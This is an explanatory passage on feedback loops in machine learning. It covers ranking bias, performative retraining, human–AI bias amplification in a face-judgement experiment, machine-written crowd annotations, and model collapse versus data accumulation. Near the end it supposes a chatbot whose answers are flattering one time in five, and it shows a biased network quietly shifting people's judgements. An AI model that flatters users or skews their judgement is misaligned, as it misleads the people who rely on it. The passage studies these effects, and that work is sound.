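| Visitors' preference and the site's rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, in proportion to clicks | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| No preference, in proportion to squared clicks | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% | over 99% |
| B preferred, in proportion to clicks | 60% | 56% | 51% | 46% | 42% |
| B preferred, in proportion to squared clicks | 60% | 61% | 63% | 67% | 73% |

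In the last row, the worse item wins because of its head start. Dividing each item's clicks by the number of times it was shown would prevent this, much as developers correct for position bias in search results. A site that always shows the item with the most clicks would drop B after one round and get no more evidence about it.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more hopeful analysis. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. In the simplest case,

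next prediction = s + β × current prediction

where s is the part of the viewing time that depends on the video itself and β is the strength of the feedback. With s = 4 minutes and β = 0.5, predictions that start at zero go to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 minutes and settle at 8. Successive changes shrink by a factor of β, so the platform can work out β from three consecutive predictions, provided nothing else is changing.

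With β = 1.2, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. Developers normally use such penalties to prevent overfitting, but here the penalty divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, and the predictions settle at

s / (1 + δ − β)

as long as 1 + δ is larger than β. With δ = 1, the video settles at 5 minutes. If β is the same for every video, the final predictions rank videos by s alone, however strong the feedback was.

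But feedback probably differs between videos. A second video with s = 3 might have β = 1.5 because its title attracts more clicks when the video is displayed more prominently. With the same penalty, its prediction settles at 6 minutes and it ranks above the first, although people would watch it less without the platform's influence. Hardt's mathematics also covers this case, in which stable predictions can differ from the underlying signal. So retraining can recover what people would have watched anyway, but a ranking based on it is reliable only if the platform's influence is fairly even across videos.

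### People who pick up a model's bias

A recommender changes what people see, and a model's answers can also change how people judge things for themselves. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people judged 53 per cent to be more sad. This bias came mostly from the first block of trials and shrank with practice.

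The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new arrays as more sad. The amplification came from noise in the labels, since people had judged only 63 per cent of the arrays correctly. When the researchers used random labels, 53 per cent of which were "sad", the network classified every array as more sad. When they used correct labels and changed just enough of them to produce the same bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When labels are only weakly related to the faces, the network gives the majority answer more often than it appears in the labels, as happened with the car at the stop sign.

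A new group of 50 people then judged arrays, saw the network's answer each time, and could change their own. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they called 49.9 per cent of arrays more sad. During the interaction, they called an average of 56.3 per cent more sad in their first judgements, rising to 61.4 per cent in the last block. They made each first judgement before seeing the network's answer to that array, so they had learned the bias.

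In a parallel experiment, participants who saw other people's answers showed no clear increase in bias. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, or a person's as an AI's, bias rose either way, but by less than when the network's answers were labelled correctly. So people seem to respond both to the consistency of a network's errors and to the label "AI". Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate program made people more accurate at judging moving dots, and that people underestimated how much a biased one had influenced them.

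The face experiment covers one pass, from people to a network and on to other people. To find out whether the bias keeps growing, a researcher would have to train another network on the second group's answers and repeat the process. Another study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, reports that people kept making a biased program's errors after it was gone. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, simulated AI suggestions could strengthen or reverse people's gender stereotypes.

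### Annotations that a machine wrote

An annotator who earns more by working faster has a reason to let a language model do the work. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text, trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries, and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The study was small. Summarising is also a task that language models make easier, so the rate would probably be lower for yes-or-no questions. The same group and colleagues later roughly halved the rate, from about 30 per cent, by asking workers not to use language models and by making the models harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste.

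More recent estimates come mostly from surveys. Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported in 2025 that 34 per cent of participants on a research platform admitted using language models to help answer open-ended questions. Detecting this use has become harder. The same year, Westwood built a program that used a language model and passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks.

Asking several people to label each item, the usual protection against labelling errors, works less well when some of them submit machine-written labels. Suppose each of three annotators independently has a 40 per cent chance of pasting in an answer from the same model. At least two of them will do so on 35 per cent of items (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³), and the majority label on those items will be the model's answer. Dawid and Skene's procedure would tend to rate these annotators as more accurate because they agree, as it would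 if one annotator copied another. A developer who paid for human judgement then trains a new model partly on an older model's answers.

### Training on a model's output

The same thing can happen to pretraining text when people publish what models write. Shumailov and colleagues studied an extreme case in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text to replace the articles, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this. Later models wrote increasingly repetitive and eventually nonsensical text, a decline known as model collapse. Keeping 10 per cent of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

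When models learn from text written by other models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one post in 1,000 uses a certain dialect word, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new posts. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. In that case, a later model trained only on these posts has no examples of the word to learn from. The word stays in the training set if the developer keeps the original posts.

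Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that errors build up without limit when each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but not when it is added to them. A simple case shows why. Each generation estimates an average from its data and then generates n new records around that estimate. Let v be the variance of the error from averaging n records. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a fresh error, and after t generations the variance is

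t × v

If the developer keeps every batch, the newest is only one of t, so its error counts for 1/t of the new average and adds v/t² to the variance:

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

This sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. After 100 generations, the variance is 100v if new data replaces the old and 1.63v if the data accumulates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same constant for linear regression, and found the same contrast when they trained small language models.

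Accumulation requires a training set that grows with every generation. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) kept all the data but trained each generation on a fixed-size sample, as a developer with a limited budget might. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. A survey also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a proof that retraining a generative model on its own output converges if the generated share of the data is small enough. Hardt extends his analysis of stable signals to repeated training on mixtures of real and generated text and reaches broadly similar conclusions. In the simplest linear version, an error in the first model never shrinks if later rounds contain no human writing. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh human writing, the error shrinks by a tenth per round, and about 12 per cent of it remains after 20 rounds.

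These results assume that human writing is independent of the models, which may no longer be true if writers pick up phrases and opinions from chatbots, as the participants in the face experiment picked up a bias. The simplest versions also assume that generated text enters the training set at random, but people choose what to publish. Suppose one in five of a chatbot's answers is flattering, and each user asks for four versions and posts a flattering one if there is one. Then 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, of the posts are flattering. By choosing what to post, the users have nearly tripled the share of flattery in the next model's training text, without writing any of it themselves.
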